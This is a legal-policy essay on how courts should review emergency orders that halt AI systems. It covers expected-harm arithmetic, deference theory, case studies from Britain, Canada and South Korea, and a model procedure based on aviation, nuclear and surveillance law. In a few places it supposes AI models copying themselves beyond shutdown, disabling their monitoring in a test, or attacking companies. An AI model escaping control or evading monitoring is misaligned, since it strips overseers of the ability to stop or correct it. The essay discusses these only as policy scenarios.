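|---|---|---|
| A court must approve the halt first, which takes three days | 0.6 × 100 × 3 | 180 |
| The halt starts at once and a court rules after 14 days | 0.4 × 10 × 14 | 56 |
| The halt starts at once and lasts a year without review | 0.4 × 10 × 365 | 1,460 |

Immediate action followed by review does the least harm of the three options. Prior approval does more than three times as much, even though the court takes only three days, because the danger continues while a sound order awaits approval. The court would have to approve the order in about 22 hours for prior approval to do as little harm as immediate action reviewed two weeks later. The unreviewed halt does the most harm because a mistaken halt lasts all year.

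However, courts make mistakes. Suppose a court has a 5% chance of lifting a sound order, and that doing so causes harm *H*. The chance that the order is sound and the court lifts it is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%, so the expected harm with review after 14 days rises to 56 + 0.03*H*. This exceeds the expected harm of 1,460 from a year without review when *H* is greater than 46,800.

That is a very large harm by the standards of the example. If the court lifted a sound order on day 14 and the danger continued at 100 a day for the remaining 351 days, *H* would be 35,100. The expected harm with review would then be about 1,109, still lower than without it. Review would be the worse choice only if the court's mistake caused something worse than the ordinary daily harm, such as letting a model copy itself to places where nobody could shut it down. People who fear that outcome have a coherent reason to distrust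 review, but their reason is judicial error, not delay. At the break-even point, the risk of error accounts for 1,404 of the expected harm and the two-week wait for 56.

If so, it makes sense to give judges more time, as long as the order stays in force while they decide. Another two weeks would add 56 to the cost. If the extra time reduced the risk of a wrong release from 5% to 4%, it would be worthwhile whenever *H* was above about 9,300. A judge who rushed in order to protect the developer could do more damage than a slow one. The danger is that a government could use this argument to justify one extension after another.

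The example leaves out the opposite mistake of upholding an unsound order. If courts did that 30% of the time, review would prevent less harm, and it would become worse than no review once *H* passed about 32,800. An unreviewed halt of only 90 days causes a loss of just 360, which lowers the break-even point to about 10,100. This gives some support to short orders without review, but not if officials keep renewing them.

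The model also treats the 60% as fixed. Officials who expect a judge to read their reasons may check the evidence more carefully, so more of their findings would be sound. They might also become too cautious and miss a real emergency. A halt that causes losses of 10 a day in the first week might cause far larger daily losses later if hospitals or banks depended on the system. A fast attack might do most of its damage in the first few hours, and waiting three days for prior approval would then lead to losses much greater than 180.

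Finally, a wrong ruling need not stay in effect for long. Appeals courts suspended the steel injunction and Judge Breyer's first order the same day the trial judges issued them. An equally quick stay would greatly reduce *H* if the danger built up over weeks, but would help much less if the model needed only an hour of freedom to escape.

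## Does judicial review make an emergency finding more legitimate?

Supporters of judicial review often argue that it makes emergency action more legitimate, which would be worth some delay and risk of error. "Legitimate" can mean that an action is lawful, that the public accepts it, or that the companies and officials who must carry it out are willing to. A court can settle whether an order is lawful, but it has much less control over acceptance and compliance, and neither always depends on a court. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving an order that no judge had reviewed.

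### Would judges do worse than officials?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known modern case for deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They think judges should uphold an emergency measure whenever the government has any rational basis for it. According to a critical review from the Brennan Center, they reason that American government has probably already taken most of the steps that improve security without reducing liberty, so it now has to trade one for the other. They argue that officials misjudge this tradeoff no more often in a crisis than at other times, but that judges do get worse, so judges should defer most when the danger is greatest.

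The claim about officials is the weak step in the argument. A crisis pushes officials to act before checking the facts and gives them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. According to the review, a model of rational decision-makers probably doesn't describe real governments well.

In The Dispatch's *Not Everything Is an Emergency*, Ilya Somin disputes the claim that judges lack the expertise to review emergency findings. He writes that "a genuine emergency does not require much expertise to detect", and gives Russia's assault on Ukraine and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. In the rare cases that require special knowledge, he says, judges can hear from experts. He thinks courts should not defer to the government's expertise until the government shows that it actually based its decision on that expertise. In the Alien Enemies Act cases, for example, the administration had rejected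 its own intelligence analysts' view of the Venezuelan government's role.

That last condition is a good one, but Somin's point about detection fits an invasion much better than an AI emergency. Nobody outside a data centre could see a model copying itself to another server, so the public couldn't tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

### Benefits that come late

David Cole, a law professor who has litigated against the government in several national-security cases, concedes that courts usually fail people during a crisis. *Judging the Next Emergency* (Cole, 2003) gives four reasons. Judges are part of the government and tend to side with it under threat. They feel unqualified to assess security claims, and often see less of the evidence than officials do. They worry that a president will ignore their ruling, and also that he will obey it and people will die as a result. In a 2002 case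 about closed immigration hearings, one appeals judge expressed this last worry to a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, adding that he had seen the second plane hit the World Trade Center. A judge deciding whether a possibly dangerous model could resume training would feel the same pressure.

Cole defends judicial review by arguing that its benefits come later. Emergency measures often outlast the emergency, so courts can judge them in calmer times, and the reasons courts give limit what officials can do in the next crisis. After the Civil War, in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court held that the president could not try a civilian before a military tribunal while the ordinary courts were open. After the Second World War, it ruled similarly on martial law in Hawaii.

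History only partly supports this argument. *Milligan* did not stop President Franklin Roosevelt from trying German saboteurs, one of whom claimed American citizenship, before a military commission in 1942. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) quotes advice from Roosevelt's attorney general that *Milligan* was "out of the way and should not again plague us". A precedent restrains the next government only if judges are willing to apply it under pressure. Cole was answering the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who had suggested that officials should openly break the law in an extreme emergency and let the political process judge them. That alternative still looks worse, because the people whom emergency measures hit hardest, such as foreigners, often can't vote.

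### When a court's approval does harm

Justice Robert Jackson thought a court could make things worse by approving an emergency measure. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu* decision, he wrote that a military order rarely outlasts the emergency, but a ruling that upholds it becomes part of the law. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need to use.

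He had a recent example in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the 1943 case in which the justices upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans and took great care to say that they were deciding nothing else. A year later the majority cited that ruling to justify forcing the same people out of their homes.

Jackson also doubted that judges could test the army's reasons. No court had taken evidence on whether the removal was necessary, so the justices had only General DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". He expected the same problem in every such case, and called such review "wholly delusive". He thought courts should not try to stop the army, but should refuse to help it by convicting people who disobeyed.

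That would keep the courts from taking part, but soldiers could still have taken Fred Korematsu from his home. Jackson's warning is more useful as advice about how to write an opinion. A judge who cannot check the evidence for an AI shutdown could say so plainly and leave the shutdown in force for a fixed period, based on the balance of hardships. Ruling that the emergency finding was sound would set a much more dangerous precedent.

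The South African courts showed that respectable legal reasoning can do serious harm. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus describes the case of Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom the police held under a law that allowed 90 days' detention for interrogation. Two judges ruled that refusing him books would amount to punishment, and that Parliament could hardly have intended to punish someone no court had convicted. In 1964 the country's highest court reversed them, reasoning that the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity. The judges' careful reasons also helped the government claim that it respected the rule of law.

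Dyzenhaus warns against confusing the rule *of* law with rule *by* law. Under rule by law, officials need only point to a statute that permits what they did. The rule of law also requires them to respect principles such as fair treatment, and judges should read emergency statutes with those principles in mind. He still thinks that courts, legislatures and governments can maintain the rule of law under great stress if they work together. On his view, judicial review makes an emergency measure more legitimate only if the government could really have lost the case.

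Vermeule, writing alone, considers this hope unrealistic. His *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) takes its title from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist and Nazi supporter who held that no law can settle in advance what an emergency will require. Vermeule finds "black holes" in American administrative law, where officials are exempt from legal limits. For instance, the APA does not cover military authority exercised in the field in time of war. He also finds "grey holes", where a legal limit exists but judges relax it in a crisis until it restrains almost no one. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (Criddle, 2010) gives as examples the "reasonableness" standard and the "good cause" exception, which lets agencies issue rules without public comment. Vermeule believes lawyers cannot get rid of these holes.

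The evidence for grey holes is mixed. A quick look at how agencies and courts had treated "good cause", posted on Law & Liberty, found a pattern "quite at odds" with Vermeule's picture, though its author declined to call this research. Agencies lost more than half of the COVID-19 cases in LeClercq's study, and the Department of Energy lost its case over the Campbell coal plant. Vermeule could fairly answer that those COVID-19 rulings began about six months into the pandemic, and that the coal-plant order had long expired. The National Guard cases are harder for him to explain, because trial judges in California and Oregon ruled against the president within days, while the troops were still deploying.

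### Asking whether the legislature agreed

Issacharoff and Pildes (2004) think both sides of this debate misdescribe what American courts have done. In *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism*, they find that judges in wartime have mostly asked whether the right institutions made the decision, and have seldom decided for themselves how serious a threat was or how much liberty people should give up. Courts often resisted when the president acted alone, but usually accepted a measure when Congress had also approved it.

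This approach suits judges who can't assess the danger. Presidents and members of Congress answer to different voters and have different incentives, so their agreement is some evidence that a measure is not just one politician's idea. The approach also explains a good deal of the case law, including President Truman's defeat over the steel mills and the 2026 tariff ruling. But it offers no protection when both branches make the same mistake. Congress had made it a crime to disobey the army's orders on the West Coast, so both branches had approved the removal of Japanese Americans.

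Old statutes cause another problem. Issacharoff and Pildes admit that Congress's approval is sometimes "more apparent than real". Congress wasn't thinking about AI when it passed IEEPA in 1977, so a judge who treated that vote as approval for halting a training run would be crediting the president with support that Congress never gave.

In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos propose a test for courts reviewing emergency measures that permanently change policy. A court would presume such a measure legitimate if it had broad support across party lines at the time of the emergency, did not fall unfairly on vulnerable groups and came with a time limit. Of their three main American examples, President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while the border wall and the cancellation of student debt fail.

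Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that the Senate had voted down a rescue for the car makers, and that the money Bush used was meant for financial institutions. They add that fear can produce a "mirage of consensus", because supporters rally and opponents keep quiet. They are right that agreement among party leaders can't make an unlawful act lawful, and the car rescue is a poor example of consensus. But support from both parties would be a good sign that the public might accept a measure, and it would help most where the public can't see the evidence and has to rely on politicians who can.

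### What researchers have measured

Nearly all of this debate relies on a handful of famous cases. Epstein and colleagues instead used all 3,344 civil-rights and civil-liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided from 1941 to 2001. To estimate how each wartime case would have ended in peacetime, they matched it with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as the justices' politics, the lower court's ruling, the importance of the case and the date. Simply comparing averages would have been misleading because the Court happened to be unusually liberal during most of the wars.

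In cases that had nothing to do with the war, people claiming a violation of their rights were about 10 percentage points less likely to win while a war was going on. Such claimants won about 49% of the time from 1953 on, so the drop is equivalent to losing roughly one win in five. In cases that arose from a war, whether the war was still going on made no detectable difference. Epstein and colleagues suggest that in those cases the justices stop balancing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress agreed, as Issacharoff and Pildes describe.

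The explanation is plausible, but only 62 of the cases arose from a war, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. Other figures suggest deference. In cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet secretary or the president was a named party, justices were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars.

In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg gathered data on how 106 countries governed in the first months of the pandemic. They concluded that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders much more than Schmitt's followers would expect. This is good evidence that review can work during an emergency. It is weaker evidence about review of an AI finding, because anyone could read the hospital figures, so judges did not have to take the danger on trust.

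None of these studies tested whether review made people more willing to accept or obey a measure. In *Binding the Bound*, Weiss (2021) suggests that Americans resisted COVID-19 rules partly because state laws let governors make nearly all of them alone. That may be true, but partisanship and dislike of the rules themselves would also explain much of the resistance.

Opinion research gives some reason to doubt how much courts matter to the public in an emergency. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter version of the study by Epstein and colleagues, reports that President Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 86% in the week of the September 11 attacks. Without waiting for a court to rule, substantial majorities in a survey of 603 people that autumn supported every proposed security power on a list except holding suspects indefinitely without charge.

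Experiments on other subjects have mixed results. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence reported in 2005 that Americans were more willing to accept a policy they opposed if they regarded the institution behind it as legitimate, which suggests that a respected court could help. In 2017 Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner published five survey experiments on presidents who act without Congress, and found that people judged such actions mainly by their party and whether they liked the policy, not by constitutional principle. Neither project tested a security finding based on secret evidence, so the claim that a court's approval would reassure the public about an AI emergency remains a guess.

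### Britain: accepting the emergency, rejecting the measure

After September 11, the British government decided to detain foreigners it suspected of terrorism but could not deport, usually because they might face torture at home. It could hold them indefinitely without trial. European human-rights law forbids this except in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", so the government formally declared one. Dyzenhaus notes that the detainees had some legal protection, since they could challenge their detention before a special tribunal that could see secret evidence. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue against that evidence on a detainee's behalf, but generally could not discuss it with him.

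Nine detainees, most of them held in London's Belmarsh prison, took their case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. On December 16, 2004, eight of the nine judges accepted that an emergency existed, some with obvious doubts. Lord Scott said the public had not forgotten the faulty intelligence that had sent British troops to Iraq. Only Lord Hoffmann disagreed, arguing that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

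The government lost anyway, by eight votes to one. Some British citizens posed a similar threat, and the government had not thought it necessary to lock them up. It also let foreign suspects go free if they agreed to leave the country, which made little sense if they were so dangerous. The judges could see both problems without secret evidence. The following July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, and three of the four had been born in Britain.

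The same method would work well on an AI finding. A judge could accept that a model was dangerous and still ask why officials left a rival model with the same abilities running, or let the developer's foreign customers keep using the dangerous one. But a court that never tests whether the danger is real gives the public no new reason to believe in it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights added that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the evidence stays secret.

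### Canada: rejecting the emergency two years later

In February 2022, lorry drivers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked the centre of Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. It banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the government ended it after nine days.

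The Act defines its terms much more fully than the American NEA does. A national emergency must be one that the provinces cannot handle and no other Canadian law can address. This kind of emergency also requires a threat to national security as defined in the law on Canada's intelligence service, which here meant serious political violence. The service had not found that the protests met that definition.

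Two judges reached different conclusions about the decision. Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry that the Act requires, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the standard, though he said reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. He acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and that he might have agreed with the ministers in their place. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

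Mosley could rule on the emergency itself because Parliament had given him a definition and because the protests had taken place in public. The government kept secret the legal advice behind its reading of the Act, which made its reasoning harder to trust, but a judge could interpret the Act without that advice. The ruling came much too late to help anyone whose account the banks had frozen in 2022. Its main effect will be on the next government that considers using the Act, which is the kind of benefit Cole describes.

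The courts ruled against both governments even though the British Parliament had passed the detention law and Canada's House of Commons had approved the declaration. Issacharoff and Pildes anticipated part of the reason when they doubted that judges should give as much weight to a legislature's agreement in a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls enough votes to get it.

### South Korea: removing the president

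President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government, warned of "anti-state forces", and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Assembly impeached him on December 14.

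On April 4, 2025, all eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. They rejected his argument that declaring martial law was a political act that no court could review. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency. The judges gave Yoon some latitude, but found no crisis that could objectively justify his judgment. They held that a hostile legislature and suspicions of election fraud did not amount to such a crisis. Yoon had also broken the required procedures, for example by failing to hold a proper cabinet discussion.

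This case was easy to judge because millions of Koreans had watched the night's events live and could see that there was no war in Seoul. If Yoon had cited intercepted messages about a North Korean cyberattack, the judges would have had a much harder job.

The case also shows that a court can have limited influence on public acceptance. In January 2025 Yoon's supporters stormed a Seoul courthouse after a judge there extended his detention on criminal charges. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to end martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers and police had judged the declaration for themselves four months before any court ruled on it.

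### When the public can't see the evidence

If a finding rests on secret evidence, people can still learn something from a court's ruling, but how much depends on how often the court rejects findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think a finding has a 60% chance of being sound, and that a deferential court would uphold 95% of sound findings and 90% of unsound ones. If it upholds this finding, the chance that the finding is sound rises only slightly, to (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90), or about 61%.

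A more demanding court might also uphold 95% of sound findings but only 40% of unsound ones, so its approval would raise the chance that a finding is sound to about 78%. A government that wants the public to believe its secret evidence therefore has some reason to prefer a court that might reject it. This works only if the court can tell sound findings from unsound ones, which is difficult when it hears only one side and the evidence is technical. It also assumes that people know how strict the court is, and most people don't follow the courts closely enough to know.

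Companies and officials are better informed than the general public. Lawyers for an AI developer, or for a cloud provider that officials had asked to cut off the developer's machines, would know whether a judge had read the logs or merely accepted a sworn statement. Review is more likely to affect what companies and officials decide than what the public thinks, though nobody seems to have measured this either.

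### When officials resist

In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln had no power to suspend habeas corpus. As Cole recounts, the army refused to produce the prisoner, John Merryman, and then refused to accept Taney's contempt order. Lincoln ignored the ruling. Congress authorised suspension two years later.

Such open defiance is rare, because governments usually have easier options. On the day of the ruling against his tariffs, President Trump used another statute to replace some of them, and after Judge Lin's decision the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the second law. The British government obeyed the Belmarsh ruling even though the judges could only declare the detention law incompatible with human rights, which left it in force. Within three months Parliament had replaced detention with curfews, electronic tags and other restrictions. These also applied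 to British citizens, so the government ended the discrimination by subjecting more people to its power.

In South Korea, investigators with a judge's warrant came to arrest Yoon on January 3, 2025, but his bodyguards blocked them. The investigators returned on January 15 with far more police, and most of the guards stood aside. A trial court later sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for offences that included obstructing the arrest.

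Officials can more easily ignore a ruling when they already control the thing in dispute. Lincoln could defy Taney by doing nothing, because the army already held Merryman. The Pentagon could keep a model off its own computers whatever a judge said. But if a court cancelled an order to shut down a developer's cluster, the developer could turn the machines back on, and officials who wanted to resist would have to find someone willing to stop it. They would be in a much stronger position if they had already seized the machines.

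## How could a law allow both immediate action and review?

Several American laws let officials act first and justify the action to a judge or a board soon afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an airline immediately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, and the attorney general can start a wiretap without a court order. An AI law could borrow from all three, but they differ on who has to ask for review, how much the reviewer may check and what happens when a deadline passes.

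### Reviewing the urgency separately

Pilots, airlines and repair stations need FAA certificates. If the FAA suspends or revokes one, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. The appeal normally puts the order on hold. But under *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), a section of the U.S. Code, the order takes effect immediately if the FAA tells the NTSB that an emergency exists and that safety requires immediate action.

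Since 2000 the holder has been able to contest that claim separately. The holder has 48 hours to petition, and the Board has five days to rule. If the Board finds no emergency that requires immediate action, the order goes back on hold. Either way, the Board has 60 days from the appeal to decide whether the order itself was justified.

Whether an AI developer broke a rule is a separate question from whether the government must act immediately. A developer might have broken a reporting rule, for example, without anyone needing to halt its model right away. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's claim of urgency at the same time as the other issues, more than six months after the finding.

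Nuclear law makes a similar separation. Under the *Orders* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the commission can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee can ask a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect without waiting for a hearing on the order itself. An AI law should probably leave out wilful violations. A developer that breaks a rule it openly disputes is acting wilfully, but its model may be no more dangerous as a result.

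Surveillance law puts the burden of going to court on the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section, part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the attorney general may authorise emergency surveillance but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The surveillance must stop if the judge refuses the order or seven days pass without one. The judge decides whether the surveillance is justified but does not review the attorney general's decision to start it before applying.

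| | Aviation | Nuclear | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to ask for review | Certificate holder, within 48 hours | Licensee, normally within 20 days | Attorney general, within 7 days |
| Who decides | NTSB law judge | Presiding officer, and the commission if the officer rules against the order | Judge of a special court |
| Deadline for the ruling | 5 days | "Expeditiously" | None, but surveillance ends on day 7 without an order |
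| Test | Would the FAA's allegations, if true, justify acting now? | Is there "adequate evidence"? | Is there probable cause to think the target is a foreign power or its agent? |
| If the reviewer disagrees | Order goes on hold | Order stays in force until the commission acts | Surveillance stops |

The surveillance model has an advantage for AI because review doesn't depend on a company being willing to sue. Under that model, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June 2026 order even though Anthropic didn't sue.

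### Who should decide?

The NTSB has its own experts and isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact. The nuclear procedure is less independent, because an officer who finds the evidence inadequate must refer the question to the commission and can't lift the order. This guards against lifting an order by mistake. Oddly, though, a licensee that loses gets a final decision, which is normally what it needs to go to court, while one that wins has to wait for the commission.

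Neither body is fully independent of the president, and President Trump dismissed a member of each in 2025. Federal judges have life tenure, which is a good reason to have a court review AI orders, even though no court has the NTSB's technical knowledge. The AI Kill Switch bill would send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, but appeals judges normally work from a written record, while trial judges can hear witnesses, as Judge Immergut did in the Portland case.

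### How much can a judge check in five days?

The NTSB's law judges originally reviewed the FAA's emergency findings only for abuse of discretion. In the Federal Register (2003), the Board dropped that test as too deferential, because the Board had expertise of its own. But it also refused to make the FAA prove its facts at this stage, because it considered an emergency finding "essentially a judgment call". Under the current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* section, a law judge holds no hearing and assumes that the FAA's allegations are true.

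The aviation industry objected strongly to the NTSB taking the FAA's facts as given. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) records a repair-station association's complaint that this made review meaningless. A transport union proposed that the FAA should have to show a substantial likelihood of winning, as a party seeking a preliminary injunction does. The NTSB replied that its review was already similar. That isn't convincing, because a court considering an injunction doesn't assume one side's facts are true.

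Its practical defence was better. It had four law judges for the whole country, who could not arrange a hearing and write a reasoned decision in five days. It did agree that the judges must consider a holder's evidence about the urgency, where appropriate. An AI law that sets a short deadline without providing enough judges can likewise leave the reviewer with little to review.

Assuming the government's facts are true would be a particularly bad rule for AI, because someone could easily raise a false alarm by misreading a log. The nuclear test suits AI better. The licensee first has to produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The commission's staff then have five days to respond to the motion, and must persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for immediate effect. The officer can hear live witnesses,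 but neither side can demand documents from the other. An AI developer could use its own logs to answer a technical mistake, but without the government's documents it would have trouble proving that the government had a bad motive.

Somin's stricter standard would require the government to prove the emergency. That is reasonable after two months, but after five days an agency might not yet have the evidence, even if it was right about the emergency.

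### Evidence, deadlines and compensation

In surveillance cases the judge usually hears only the government, because telling a suspected spy about a wiretap would defeat its purpose. An AI developer already knows that its machines are off, so the government has less to hide. Aviation law is a better model. Since 2012 the FAA has had to give the certificate holder the releasable part of its investigative report, which excludes information such as the names of confidential sources. If the FAA fails to do this without a good excuse, the law judge must dismiss the case. A similar penalty would give an agency a strong reason to disclose its AI evidence promptly.

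Review deadlines also need consequences if they are missed. FISA's deadline is strict because the surveillance ends when time runs out, though Congress has extended the limit from 24 hours in the U.S. Code (1994) to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Rail law is looser because the official who issued an order can extend it. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section, a rail-safety order lapses if a requested review isn't finished in 30 days, unless the transport secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues. Under the AI Kill Switch bill, the secretary's failure to answer counts as a refusal to reconsider, so the agency loses nothing by not answering.

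None of the three main procedures compensates a company for business lost to a mistaken order. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets some people who defeat the government recover their legal costs if the government's position wasn't substantially justified. The Act covers only businesses with a net worth of up to $7 million and no more than 500 employees, which rules out the largest AI developers. In *Green Aviation Management v. FAA* (2012), the FAA withdrew its complaint and a law judge dismissed the case permanently. The D.C. Circuit held that this counted as a win for the company under the Act. Otherwise, an agency could avoid paying legal costs by dropping any case it expected to lose.

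FISA also bars lawsuits against communications providers for assisting with surveillance under a court order or an emergency request. An AI law would need a similar protection for cloud providers, which might otherwise hesitate to cut off a customer for fear of being sued.

### What have reformers proposed?

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was an early attempt to write AI emergency powers into law. The Center, an advocacy group in Washington, offered it to Congress as a model bill that also included permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring and a new government office. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, wrote in Reason that the emergency powers would last six months. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Requiring the president's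 approval would have restrained an overzealous administrator, but not a president who wanted to misuse the powers.

In April 2025 the Center published a successor, *Model Legislation*, which kept the emergency powers and based permits on independent private audits. Congress enacted neither version.

Later proposals, including the Kill Switch bill, give courts an explicit role. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set safety standards for AI developers. If those standards were not enough to address an imminent threat, the government could intervene under a "residual emergency authority, subject to prompt judicial review". That is the right combination, but "prompt" could mean five days or five months, so the statute would have to set a deadline.

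*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) addresses emergency powers generally. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and the law professor Joshua Braver would end a declaration under the NEA after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless a new law continued it. Somin would limit action under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended it, and would let courts examine whether sanctions really respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". He would also allow IEEPA sanctions only against authoritarian states. The Brennan Center prefers a 30-day limit on declarations.

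Braver and Somin's forthcoming chapter, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), repeats Somin's call for judicial review without deference. The proposed reforms would deal well with emergencies that last for decades. They would do less for a developer whose machines are off this week, because two weeks is a long time to wait and Congress is poorly placed to evaluate server logs. Congressional approval is better treated as a separate check on long emergencies. To become law, the reforms would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

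### One possible procedure

The following procedure is only an illustration. It combines the parts that seem to work best, and a legislature could reasonably choose other numbers.

1. The commerce secretary signs a sworn statement of what the AI system did, how the government knows and why the danger can't wait. The order can halt the system, disconnect it and preserve its records, but can't delete anything. It takes effect at once, and the secretary informs the court the same day.
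2. Within 24 hours the developer receives the unclassified evidence. The judge receives everything. A lawyer and an engineer for the developer, both with security clearances, can see the secret technical evidence.
3. The developer has 48 hours to contest the urgency, and a trial judge with a technical adviser rules within five days of the challenge. The government has to show adequate evidence for its facts and for acting immediately.
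4. If the developer doesn't contest the order, the secretary must still apply for the court's approval within seven days, or the order ends.
5. If the judge rejects the order, it stays in force for another 48 hours so that an appeals court can decide whether to suspend the ruling.
6. If the judge approves it, the order can last up to 60 days from signing. To continue it, the government must prove at a full hearing, with current evidence, that its facts are more likely true than not.
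7. If the court finds that the order lacked adequate evidence, the department pays for the idle machines and the developer's legal costs from its own budget. Dropping the order early doesn't cancel the claim. Nobody can sue a company for obeying the order.

The secretary signs instead of the president so that the APA applies. The 48-hour delay in the fifth step guards against the mistaken release of a dangerous system, which was the main risk of review in the earlier calculation.

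### A false alarm

Suppose a developer's scheduled backup copies a model's weights to a server in another state, and an official who sees them there concludes that the model has copied itself. The developer files its backup schedule and access logs that evening, the technical adviser checks them, and the judge rejects the order by the fifth day. The machines restart about a week after they stopped, and the government pays for the lost time. Under the aviation rule, the judge would have started by assuming that the model had escaped.

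The procedure works less well when the official's mistake is in predicting what a model will do. If a model did disable its monitoring in a test, the judge would probably find adequate evidence of danger even if the model would never do so in ordinary use. The halt could last the full 60 days. A rival might overtake the developer in that time, and the developer would receive no compensation because the official had acted on reasonable evidence. Congress could compensate every developer whose model turned out to be safe, but someone would have to establish that the model was safe, and officials might become too reluctant to act.

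Customers would also suffer. A hospital that relied on the model would lose it for at least a week and would have no claim under this procedure.

### A real emergency that lasts hours

If AI agents were breaking into one company after another on a Saturday night, the procedure wouldn't delay the secretary, who needs only a short sworn statement. But it wouldn't help much either, because the attack might end before the judge had read the file.

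Officials might not know whom to order to stop, as in the first days after the Hugging Face attack. FISA partly addresses this problem by allowing a surveillance order to describe a target whose identity is unknown. The order can also cover places the government hasn't yet identified, but the government must normally tell the court about each new one within ten days. An AI order could similarly describe a system by its behaviour and apply to any cloud provider found to be running it. Someone would still have to trace the agents first, and the order couldn't reach servers abroad.

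A court would review the secretary's action only afterwards. The claim for compensation would keep the case from becoming moot, so a judge could still rule on whether the secretary had good reason to act.

### An official acting in bad faith

The procedure protects companies least when an official acts in bad faith. An official who wanted to hurt a company could halt its model just before a launch and withdraw the order on the fourth day, before any ruling. The company could claim compensation for its idle machines, but not for the ruined launch. A ban on second orders based on the same facts would help, though a determined official could find new facts to cite.

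Low standards of proof also make lying easier. "Adequate evidence" can consist largely of an official's sworn statement, and the judge has only a few days to test it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in FISA applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, even though these were ordinary applications, with more time for checking than an emergency allows. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in the process. In 2024 Congress required the attorney general to issue procedures to ensure that applications targeting Americans are accurate and complete. A developer's engineer could catch some false technical claims that a judge hearing only the government would miss, but not an invented intelligence report from abroad.

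An official might also get what he wants by making a threat, as Hegseth did to Anthropic, which leaves a court much less to review than an order would. A new shutdown power would make such threats more credible, which is a drawback of creating the power.

Finally, a president could avoid the procedure by using IEEPA or export controls. Congress could make the new law the only way to halt an AI system, as it made FISA the only route for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country. After September 11, President Bush authorised wiretaps outside FISA anyway, and the public didn't learn of them until December 2005. An AI developer, by contrast, would know immediately that it had been ordered to shut down its machines.
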